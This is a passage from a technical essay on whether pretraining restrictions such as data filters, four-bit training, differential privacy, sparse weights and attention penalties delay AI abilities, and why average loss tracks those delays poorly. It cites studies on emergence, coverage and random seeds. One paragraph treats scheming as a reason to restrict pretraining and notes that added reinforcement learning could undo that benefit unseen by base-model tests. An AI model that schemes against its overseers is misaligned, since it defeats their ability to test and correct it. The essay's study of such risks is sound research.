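Progress in capability and progress in loss have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived and companies turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was falling slowly throughout that period. In early 2026, progress in loss sped up but progress on capability indexes did not.

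In the note that Techkoll reports, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that the second mismatch arises because some models use additional output better than others. The same difference may explain the first mismatch. A model that uses extra tokens well can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, so it gains a lot from a long answer, while another model with the same loss may ramble and gain almost nothing.

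As an illustration, a model that writes n tokens might score a + u·log₁₀(n), where a depends on pretraining loss and u measures how well the model uses more output. Two models with equal loss could both have a = 30, but one could have u = 5 and the other u = 15 (invented numbers). They would score 35 and 45 if limited to 10 tokens, and 50 and 90 if allowed 10,000.

According to the METR researchers, OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between base-model quality and the use of output (u), and models can use output flexibly on capability indexes. The first reasoning models may therefore have gained mostly in u, which would have raised their scores without changing loss. If OpenAI's 2026 models gained more from pretraining and less in u, their loss would have dropped quickly while their scores kept rising at the old rate.

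This is still a hypothesis, and METR describes such notes as unfinished work that gets less review than its reports. Giving several models the same strict output limit could test it. If it is right, models with equal loss should then score more alike, and the break of early 2026 should appear in the scores.

If the hypothesis is right, a loss threshold applies only to a given output limit. A model that can't solve a problem in 100 tokens may solve it in 10,000, so the more output a test allows, the higher the loss at which the ability first appears. To measure how much a restriction delays an ability, a developer would have to give the restricted and unrestricted models the same output limit. A developer who lets the restricted model write more may find no delay in its scores, but will pay for the extra output every time someone uses the model.

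### What post-training needs from a base model

Reinforcement learning can strengthen good answers only if the model sometimes produces them. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this requirement mathematically, starting from a simpler method called Best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring program keeps the best one. Earlier work had found that success at Best-of-N strongly indicates how well a model will do after reinforcement learning.

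Let π(y|x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x under some source of good answers, and let π̂(y|x) be the probability that the model gives the same answer. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N

when y is drawn from the source. It is the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times too unlikely. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. For reinforcement learning the theory is less complete, though researchers believe that it needs some form of coverage too.

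Loss is related to coverage but contains less information. Both depend on the logarithm of π/π̂, which is the extra loss the model incurs on an answer. Average loss depends only on the mean of this extra loss, while coverage depends on how often it is very large.

Suppose, for example, that the unrestricted model always solves a set of problems with 100-token solutions, and that two restrictions each raise the average loss on those solutions by 0.02 nats per token. The first restriction spreads the increase evenly, adding 2 nats to the total loss on every solution, which makes each one 7.4 times less likely. The second has no effect on four problems in five but adds 10 nats to the total loss on each of the other solutions, which makes them about 22,000 times less likely.

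| Attempts per problem | Problems solved if the harm is even | Problems solved if the harm is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 80% |
| 10 | 77% | 80% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The concentrated restriction looks far less harmful than the even one when the model gets a single attempt at each problem, but it is the only one that still does any harm when the model gets 100. The evenly weakened model would still produce plenty of good solutions for reinforcement learning to strengthen. The model with concentrated damage would almost never produce a right answer to the damaged fifth of the problems. A restriction that removes documents on one subject is likely to cause this concentrated kind of harm.

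Chen and colleagues also give a formal counterpart to the letter Z example. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases and a model learns only from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the event. If none does, the model gives the event a probability of zero and its expected loss is infinite, but coverage fails only in the one case in 1,000 where the event happens. Post-training can proceed as normal for everything else.

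They do prove one link from loss to coverage. If D is the model's average extra loss over a whole answer, then

Cov_N ≤ D/ln(N/e)

for any N of at least e (about 2.7). So a low enough loss guarantees good coverage. But D usually grows with the length of the answer, which makes the guarantee useless for long ones. An extra loss of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. The right-hand side is then above 1, and so tells us nothing, until N exceeds about 1.3 billion attempts.

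Actual coverage can be much better than this bound. Chen and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about graphs (networks of points and links) and varied the length of the problems. By the end of training, the extra loss was proportional to problem length, but coverage did not depend on length. They also saw coverage get worse while loss was still improving. When a model had many attempts at each problem, coverage predicted its success better than loss did.

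A developer usually can't calculate coverage, because nobody knows the true probabilities of good answers. Instead, the developer can let each base model try every problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. If the restricted model solves fewer even after thousands of attempts, its loss penalty probably understates the harm.

### Whether post-training can recover a delay

Post-training can make up for a small loss penalty if the goal is a fixed level of ability. On Kaplan's figures, reinforcement learning added more than twice as many points to GPT-4o's score as a penalty of 0.02 nats would probably remove. A restricted model can catch up with an unrestricted competitor that uses the same post-training only if it gains more from it, as the models with stronger weight decay did, or if the task is easy enough that both end up near a perfect score.

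Catching up through additional reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare it with letting a model write more. Developers typically needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation when answering. If the same relationship holds for smaller gains, matching the benefit of three times as much output would take about nine times as much reinforcement learning. Ord argues that the early gains were affordable only because companies started with very little reinforcement learning, and that most later gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which makes the model more expensive to run.

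If the restricted model never succeeds at a task, more reinforcement learning of the same kind won't help, because there is nothing to reward. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions can get it started. This is reasonable when the skill was removed by accident, for instance when a filter meant for documents about AI testing also removed useful material on statistics. It makes no sense when the developer withheld the knowledge on purpose, since the examples would put it back.

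Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Similarly, if a developer restricts pretraining to make scheming less likely, then makes up the lost ability with much more reinforcement learning, the added training might undo the benefit. Tests of the base model come too early to detect this, so the developer would have to test the finished model to find out whether the restriction still reduces scheming.

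## What causes abrupt learning, and whether average loss tracks it

When a model gains an ability, it predicts some tokens better, and its average loss falls a little. Abilities and lower loss therefore tend to appear together, though loss can also fall without the model gaining the ability. How long a restriction delays an ability depends on which tokens the restriction affects and what was keeping the model from learning that ability.

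### How little one skill adds to the average

In a hypothetical example, a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and raises the probability of the right token there from 10% to 74%, which lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. Learning it lowers average loss by 0.0002 nats, or about three days of progress at OpenAI's pace from 2022 to early 2026. That change is too small to see when comparing two training runs.

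A restriction that blocks this skill raises average loss by 0.0002 nats, and the model never learns the skill. Making the model worse only at tokens that contain a Z, as in the earlier example, raises average loss by 0.02 nats, a hundred times as much, but the skill may still appear on time. A less efficient design that slows all learning equally could also add 0.02 nats, and it would delay the skill. The table compares the three cases with the delay formula for a constant penalty, for a skill that appears at a margin of 0.10 nats.

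| What the restriction does | Penalty at the threshold (nats) | Delay factor from the formula | Actual delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the skill | 0.0002 | 1.01 | Never learned |
| Makes only tokens with a Z harder to predict | 0.02 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Slows all learning, so that reducible loss is 20% higher | 0.02 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

The size of a penalty therefore says little about the delay unless the developer also knows where the penalty falls.

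In real models, too, a minority of tokens accounts for most of the loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the loss of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common but added almost nothing to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens the models predicted badly, with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats. A restriction that made those tokens slightly harder to predict could raise the average noticeably without affecting any skill the developer cares about.

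*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by type of token and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

### Skills in order of how often they help

Michaud and colleagues also proposed a theory of how a smooth loss curve can arise from abrupt learning. It assumes that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given piece or has not. Models learn the most useful pieces first, and the usefulness of the pieces follows a power law. The kth most common piece helps with a share of tokens

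p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose each piece lowers the loss by the same number of nats wherever it helps. For a model that has learned the first n pieces, the reducible loss is the sum of the reductions it would get from learning the rest, which is proportional to n^(−α). If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and loss follows a scaling law with exponent α. The curve looks smooth because it is the sum of very many small drops.

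In one demonstration, small networks were trained on 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then fell suddenly, generally earlier for more common subtasks, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

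In this theory every skill has a loss threshold, because a model always learns the kth skill after the same k − 1 others and so always has the same loss at that point. That would produce the pattern Du and colleagues found, in which models of different sizes rose above chance at the same loss. But the loss only measures how far the model has got through a fixed sequence of skills. It doesn't cause the model to learn them, and a restriction can change the sequence.

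If a restriction blocks one skill and leaves the rest alone, the model learns every other skill at the same point in training as it otherwise would. Its loss is higher by the amount the blocked skill would have reduced it, so the loss threshold for each later skill rises by exactly that penalty.

A data filter might instead remove 90% of the text that calls for a skill. In the theory, training time is proportional to 1/p_k, so the model would need ten times as many tokens to learn the skill. This would take ten times the compute if the model stays the same size, and 100 times if the developer enlarges the model in proportion to the data. For the skill in the example above, the loss penalty would never exceed 0.0002 nats.

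By contrast, if an architecture needs 10% more parameters to store each skill, every skill requires a model 10% larger, but the skills still appear in the same order and each at the same loss. Matching loss gives the right delay in this case.

It is uncertain how well the theory describes real language models. Pythia's loss improved at several model sizes on most tokens, and dropped just once on only some. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but they say the assumption that skills are discrete is probably their riskiest, and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped tokens by which parameters the model would adjust to predict them better, and found recognizable skills such as continuing a numbered list. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the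 method's uncertainty is at least 0.2.

The theory also implies that β, the exponent for data, equals α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data, β is slightly larger than α.

The assumption about training time is also open to doubt. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that time proportional to 1/p_k only makes sense for plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with optimizers that adjust the step size for each parameter. It proposes a domino model instead, in which skills are learned one after another at a steady rate, and this seems to fit published scaling laws better. In that case, slowing one early skill would also delay unrelated skills that come later, but only slightly. If each skill takes one unit of time and an early one takes ten instead, the thousandth skill is learned less than 1% late.

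### Skills that depend on other skills

The quantization model also treats skills as independent, a gap that both *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) and Michaud and colleagues themselves point out. Most abilities that worry or interest developers combine several skills.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give the example of a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To know who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of "because", and some knowledge of demonstrations. A model that gives each reading a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on a question about who "they" are. All of that loss is reducible, because a person has no doubt about the answer.

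Arora and Goyal treat text as a collection of short pieces, each of which calls for several skills drawn at random. They attach test questions to each piece and assume that a model's loss on the questions closely tracks its reducible loss on the text. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on the pieces that call for that skill. Because the skills are mixed at random, a small number of wrong answers cannot give many skills a high error rate. The resulting guarantees have the form "at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 16%", and they get stronger as reducible loss falls.

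If reducible loss halves, the theory's guarantee for single skills extends to pairs of skills. A second halving extends it to groups of four. There are far too many such groups for the training text to contain them all, so the model must be combining skills in ways it has never seen. The guarantee is a minimum, and a real model may learn combinations sooner.

This theory supports the delay argument more than the quantization model does. If the guarantee for single skills starts at a reducible loss of 0.20 nats, pairs need 0.10 and groups of four need 0.05. A constant penalty of 0.02 nats would then delay the three guarantees by factors of 1.8, 3.5 and 18, so more complex abilities are delayed longer. A proportional penalty would delay all three by the same factor.

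But if a guarantee covers only 80% of skills, a model could still fail completely at the other 20%. A restriction aimed at one subject could do all its damage among those skills. Arora and Goyal also acknowledge that real text falls into clusters, such as news or mathematics, and that their theory cannot predict how fast loss falls within each one.

In one experiment, image generators suddenly gained an ability after one part of it lagged. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained models to draw objects of a requested shape, size and color. The training images left out certain combinations, including small blue triangles. The models soon got shapes and sizes roughly right but kept drawing in red, the majority color. Around the 20th pass through the data, they could draw blue objects in combinations that differed from the training images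 in one property. They suddenly became able to draw small blue triangles, which differed in two properties, around the 40th pass.

The score for a combination was the product of the scores for shape, size and color, so a poor result on color held the whole score down. Okawa and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula. If an ability needs n component skills and the model has a probability p of learning each one at any training step, the probability that it has learned all of them by step t is

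(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

For n above 1, this stays near zero and then climbs steeply. To see the effect of a restriction, suppose two components have p = 0.01 and a slower one has p = 0.001 (invented numbers). The model then has an even chance of having the whole ability after about 695 steps. A restriction that halves p for the slow component doubles that time to 1,386 steps. Halving p for one of the fast components raises it to about 722, a delay of 4%. The two restrictions could easily have the same loss penalty, or the one that causes the shorter delay could have the larger penalty.

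The formula assumes that components develop independently, and the drawing task is very simple. In a test on photographs of faces, the order of learning only partly followed the same pattern. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* does cite some support from language models, including work on checkpoints in which component tasks were learned before composite ones. It also cites a finding that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. That finding complicates the claim that a penalty on unrelated tokens is harmless, because a developer may not know which tokens are unrelated.

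### Why a skill can take so long to start

A transformer uses attention to set how much each earlier token influences a prediction. Many skills need sparse attention, which is concentrated on a few tokens. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) analyzed why models learn it abruptly.

At the start of training, attention is spread evenly. If only one token out of 512 matters, it gets 1/512 of the attention and barely affects the prediction. The model therefore gets little feedback on how to use that token, and until it can use the token, it gains almost nothing by attending to it more. The model slowly learns some use for the token, so attending to it more starts to help. More attention then gives clearer feedback on how to use the token. Each improvement speeds up the other, and after a long plateau the loss on the task drops suddenly.

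In the simplest version that Zucchet and colleagues studied, the plateau grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text and shrank in proportion to the number of times the relevant token appeared. In a small standard transformer, both effects were somewhat weaker, and halving the repetitions made the plateau about 1.7 times as long. On a harder task, in which the model had to look up one item in a list of pairs, doubling the number of pairs made learning take almost five times as long.

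In the lookup task, repetition within a text sped up learning by up to four times, but with too much repetition the model learned shortcuts that failed on ordinary examples. Restricting data could therefore delay a skill by removing repetition, even if the remaining text kept all the information.

For one skill, researchers can predict the timing well. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the attention heads (separate units of attention within a layer) behind induction, the ability that Howe forecast. They found that these heads form after about

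e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

training tokens. B here is the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each adjustment to its parameters, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Predicted and observed timings had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. The timing also varied little across three seeds. With sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed.

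A change that lowers average loss can also delay an ability. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 lowered the models' final loss. According to the formula, it also raised the number of tokens needed to form the heads from about 19 million to 110 million, so the larger batch size took almost six times the compute to produce the skill. All the models still had the skill by the end of training, because they trained on a billion tokens, far more than either figure.

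### Runs that differ only in seed

Two runs with the same data and model design can end up with different abilities, although the theories so far treat the arrival of a skill as determined by those two factors. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) measured how often such runs differ in ability by training many models that differed only in their seeds.

For one task, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. The smallest models all failed. Once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. Beyond that size, the share of runs that got at least 20% of the answers right rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could see either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump,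 depending on the seed. The split between successful and failed runs remained when they gave partial credit by scoring each answer on the loss of its worst-predicted token.

They then tried a real language model, Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture.

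| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Result across 80 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most near 0% accuracy |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Above 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around 25% or above |

Since guessing earns 25%, a model near zero was not producing valid answers. The split is therefore mainly between runs that learned the multiple-choice format and runs that did not, which makes it weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Resetting two layers is also only a rough substitute for a new pretraining run.

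The result still matters for the delay argument. Across seeds, the models' loss on MMLU answers formed separate clusters, but the distribution of their overall training loss had a single smooth peak, so average loss didn't reveal that the runs had produced two kinds of model. The runs all used the same data, architecture and amount of training, so even the weaker claim that equal loss means equal ability within one training recipe can fail for particular skills.

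Some runs may never gain the ability. Zhao and colleagues trained other models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English grammar rule and a shortcut based on word order. With most random seeds, six-layer models learned the rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguish it from the shortcut, but with some seeds they learned the shortcut and scored 0%. A few kept the shortcut even when all the additional training sentences favored the rule.

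Scores that average over many skills vary much less. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of the same model had average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. If each skill appears at a partly random time, early and late appearances largely cancel out in the average. This may be why scores on broad exams such as MMLU can track loss steadily even if individual skills do not.

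### Attention patterns and the timing of emergence

Berti and colleagues argue that a claim of emergence is most convincing when researchers can find an internal mechanism that explains the ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) identifies such mechanisms for a few simple skills and tracks when each seed learns them. The study used five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and 154 checkpoints per run.

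They tested four skills: copying a sequence, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. For each skill, they used one example and looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct. In the copying task, the model was given the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and had to predict 9.

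The point at which models learned to copy the sequence varied widely between seeds at the same model size, though larger models learned earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned to, while all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Within each run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a smooth measure, so the scoring did not create the jump.

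At the same time, attention patterns changed. In a copying model, one head began to focus on the previous token and another on the token to be copied. To test whether such patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before the jump and replaced only the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after it. This recovered most of the increase in probability, so the rest of the earlier model was already nearly able to do the task. They chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same example, which probably makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is.

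Artificial tasks gave cleaner evidence because the researchers knew which tokens the model should attend to. In one task, the model had to apply a simple rule to three neighboring cells. With 512 cells in the row, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention toward the right cells, it began to learn after about 100 steps. The model could learn the rule easily once it attended to the right cells, so finding them was the obstacle.

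This suggests that restricting a model's architecture will delay a skill if it makes the relevant attention pattern harder to find. Adding attention heads sped up learning in these tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. MLP-Mixer, an alternative architecture, learned one artificial task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the rule with neighboring cells. A new architecture could therefore speed up some abilities and delay others, and its average loss would not show which.

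The Pythia results cover elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the onset varied even between examples of the same skill. Nobody has shown that sparse attention also determines when large models learn to prove theorems or write software. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learn earlier, but Aoyama and colleagues found that size did not matter for induction heads. Models of all sizes may form the right heads at the same time, but smaller ones may need longer to use them reliably.

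### The delay as a shift in probability

If an ability's onset varies by seed, the ability has no single compute threshold. Let P(C) be the probability that an unrestricted run has the ability after compute C, and P_r(C) the same probability for a restricted run. The developer can choose a level, such as 50%, and define the delay factor as the compute at which P_r reaches that level divided by the compute at which P does.

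For example, let C₅₀ be the compute at which half of unrestricted runs have the ability, and suppose the odds of having it at compute C are (C/C₅₀)². A restriction then multiplies the compute needed for every level by 3.5, which is the factor for a constant penalty of 0.02 nats at a margin of 0.10.

| Compute, as a multiple of C₅₀ | Unrestricted runs with the ability | Restricted runs with the ability |
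|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 42% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99% |

The restriction matters most at intermediate amounts of compute. At C₅₀, if the developer did ten runs of each kind, on average five unrestricted runs and about one restricted run would succeed. At ten times that compute, the difference in success rates is much smaller, so the developer would need about 44 runs of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error.

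Comparing a single pair of runs can easily give the wrong answer. In this example, the restricted run would gain the ability first about 15% of the time, or about 31% if the delay factor were 1.8 instead of 3.5.

The random seed matters more for some abilities than for others. Howe's 30 runs all learned induction within a factor of 1.3 of each other in training time, so a 3.5-fold delay would be obvious from one pair of runs. For skills that some of the small Pythia models never learned, ten seeds would give only a rough estimate of the delay.

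A restriction can also lower the probability that a run ever gains an ability. If 95% of unrestricted runs eventually gain it but only 60% of restricted runs do, the delay factor might be small at the 50% level but would be infinite at the 80% level. Longer training would not give the failed runs the ability, but starting again with a new seed might, and that is cheap for a small model. A developer with one restricted frontier model that lacks the ability could not easily tell whether the ability was delayed or the seed was unlucky.

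## Training restrictions that have been tried, with their loss penalties and effects

Testing the delay argument requires training one model with a restriction and one without, then comparing their losses and abilities. Researchers have done roughly this for several restrictions, mostly for unrelated reasons such as making training cheaper or keeping data private. Some restrictions affect nearly everything a model learns, while others block one particular mechanism. For restrictions that block one mechanism, average loss is a poor guide to ability.

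### Four-bit training

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers. Chips do this faster when each number uses fewer bits, but this makes rounding coarser. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses four bits per number, which can express only eight magnitudes from 0 to 6, each with a plus or minus sign, so every block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor that adjusts the range.

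NVIDIA (2025), in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of the network in four-bit precision, and trained the same design in eight-bit precision for comparison. The four-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end, but the two models' test scores hardly differed.

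| Test | Eight-bit | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.9 | 57.4 |

These scores are too noisy to rule out a modest delay. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models three times each with NVIDIA's recipe. Final losses differed between repeats by less than 0.07%, so a 1.5% loss gap is easy to detect. Scores varied much more, by 1% to 2% of the score on MMLU, 6% to 10% on MMLU-Pro and 6% to 7% on programming. The score differences in the table are about as large as this variation or smaller.

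NVIDIA's data allow a rough estimate of the delay. In a smaller experiment, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, NVFP4's final loss was about 1.5% higher than that of 16-bit training, and the loss of MXFP4, a cruder four-bit format, was about 2.5% higher. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If closing each percentage point of the gap takes the same proportional increase in tokens, NVFP4 would need 1.36^1.5, or about 1.6, times as many tokens to match 16-bit training. The true factor is probably somewhat larger, because further reductions in loss require progressively more tokens. Even so, NVIDIA's chips multiply four-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer could still reach the same loss sooner with NVFP4.

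Lower loss also didn't reliably raise test scores. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA switched a later model from 4-bit to 8-bit precision for a stretch near the end of training. Loss improved, but no test showed a sustained gain. Agrusa and colleagues' improved recipe lowered the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by about a quarter of a percentage point, but the model did worse in four of six test categories, though most of the drops were smaller than the noise.

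The loss penalty from four-bit training seems to shrink as models grow, which is evidence against a constant penalty, the kind that causes the longest delays. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of just under 1% for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token and under 0.6% for one that uses 8 billion. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an average gap below 0.4% for a much larger model. That last figure may understate the gap, because NVIDIA didn't train a full high-precision version of the model. It took checkpoints from the four-bit run, continued each in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and measured how much the loss improved. The penalty is also small in nats. The losses in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) imply that NVFP4 raised loss by 0.02 nats in one comparison, from about 2.169 to 2.189.

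Small models and short runs were a poor guide to how four-bit training performs at larger scale. Earlier work had trained small models successfully with every layer in four bits, but when Agrusa and colleagues tried a similar recipe at 8 billion parameters, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. When they compared recipes, the weaker ones often looked better at first, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens.

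### Differentially private training

Differential privacy guarantees that no single example has much influence on the trained model. Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance. A smaller ε (epsilon), called the privacy budget, means stronger privacy. To meet the budget, developers limit each example's effect on each training step and add random noise to the result.

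Google trained a 1-billion-parameter model with differential privacy, using ε = 2 and applying the guarantee to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (2025) compares it with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
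| ARC Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team concludes that private training today produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years ago. Lack of compute doesn't explain the gap. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, or 53 trillion tokens counting repeats. That is about 3·10^23 FLOPs by the 6·N·D estimate, about 16 times what OpenAI used for the smallest version of GPT-3 that did well at arithmetic.

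The team published no loss gap between VaultGemma and an ordinary model, so there is no predicted delay to compare with the five years. Gemma 3 also isn't a matched control, because VaultGemma was trained on the data used for an older model, Gemma 2. Still, the gap between their scores varied widely by test, with VaultGemma scoring 6% lower than Gemma 3 on SIQA and 72% lower on TriviaQA. A likely reason is that many facts appear in only a few documents, and the method limits what a model can learn from any one document. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found VaultGemma less accurate than every ordinary Gemma model it tested. On facts from Wikipedia, its average accuracy score was 22.0, against 26.6 for the weakest of the others.

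Differential privacy may permanently prevent some abilities, because it can keep loss from falling to their thresholds. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using different amounts of noise. They used these runs to estimate the best loss for each combination of compute, data and privacy budget. With text from 100 million people and a privacy budget (ε) of 1, the estimated loss stopped improving at about 10^20 FLOPs, and more compute brought little or no benefit unless the developer also collected more data or accepted weaker privacy.

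### Sparse weights

OpenAI has tried a restriction meant to make models easier to understand. Each unit in an ordinary network connects to very many others, which makes it hard to trace how the network reaches an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights (connection strengths) to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

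They then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping it good at a simple task, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a piece of text. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. In some cases the researchers could explain this part completely. One model counted how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the earlier opening brackets, so they correctly predicted that a long enough list would make it fail.

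Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If compute grows fivefold per year, this delays training by roughly three to four years. The loss penalty is also large. If the exponent from the Chinchilla refit holds for Python code, a model that needs 100 times as much compute has 2.3 times the reducible loss of an ordinary model at equal compute, and one that needs 1,000 times as much has 3.4 times the loss.

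Because Gao and colleagues define capability as pretraining loss, their figure cannot show whether abilities are delayed by the same factor. Matching models on loss may be reasonable here, since the tokens that are hard to predict are largely the same for sparse and ordinary models. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in ordinary models of similar capability.

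### Suppressing attention to grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tracked when a grammatical ability appeared, which nobody did for the restrictions described above. They trained BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Partway through training, some of BERT's attention heads suddenly begin to focus on grammatically related words. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds".

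Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Both changes happened during a steep fall in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. They also appeared with graded measures, so they weren't caused by pass-or-fail scoring.

To test whether the attention pattern causes the ability, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective to penalize attention between grammatically connected words. In other runs, they rewarded this attention or penalized it for only the first 3,000 steps. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests, used here after fine-tuning the models.

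| Attention to grammatical neighbors | Loss | BLiMP (chance is 0.50) | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalized for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Average loss did not predict the order of the grammar scores. Rewarding the attention pattern raised loss by 0.62 nats without harming the grammar score, while penalizing it raised loss by only 0.25 nats but lowered the score. GLUE scores did tend to be lower when loss was higher, as one would expect of a test that averages over many skills.

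Without the attention pattern, the model lost the sudden rise but kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar is therefore a little strong, and they acknowledge that the model found other ways to handle some grammar. The penalty also discourages attention to words that may be useful for things other than grammar, so some of the damage may be unrelated to it.

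The timing of the restriction mattered as much as its strength. Penalizing the pattern for 3,000 steps did no harm and gave a slight advantage, which longer training erased. When the penalty lasted much longer, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came. The worst time to lift it was around step 6,000, when the model was partway through learning a different strategy. A developer therefore can't assume an ability will catch up once the restriction ends.

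### Removing the training signal for copying

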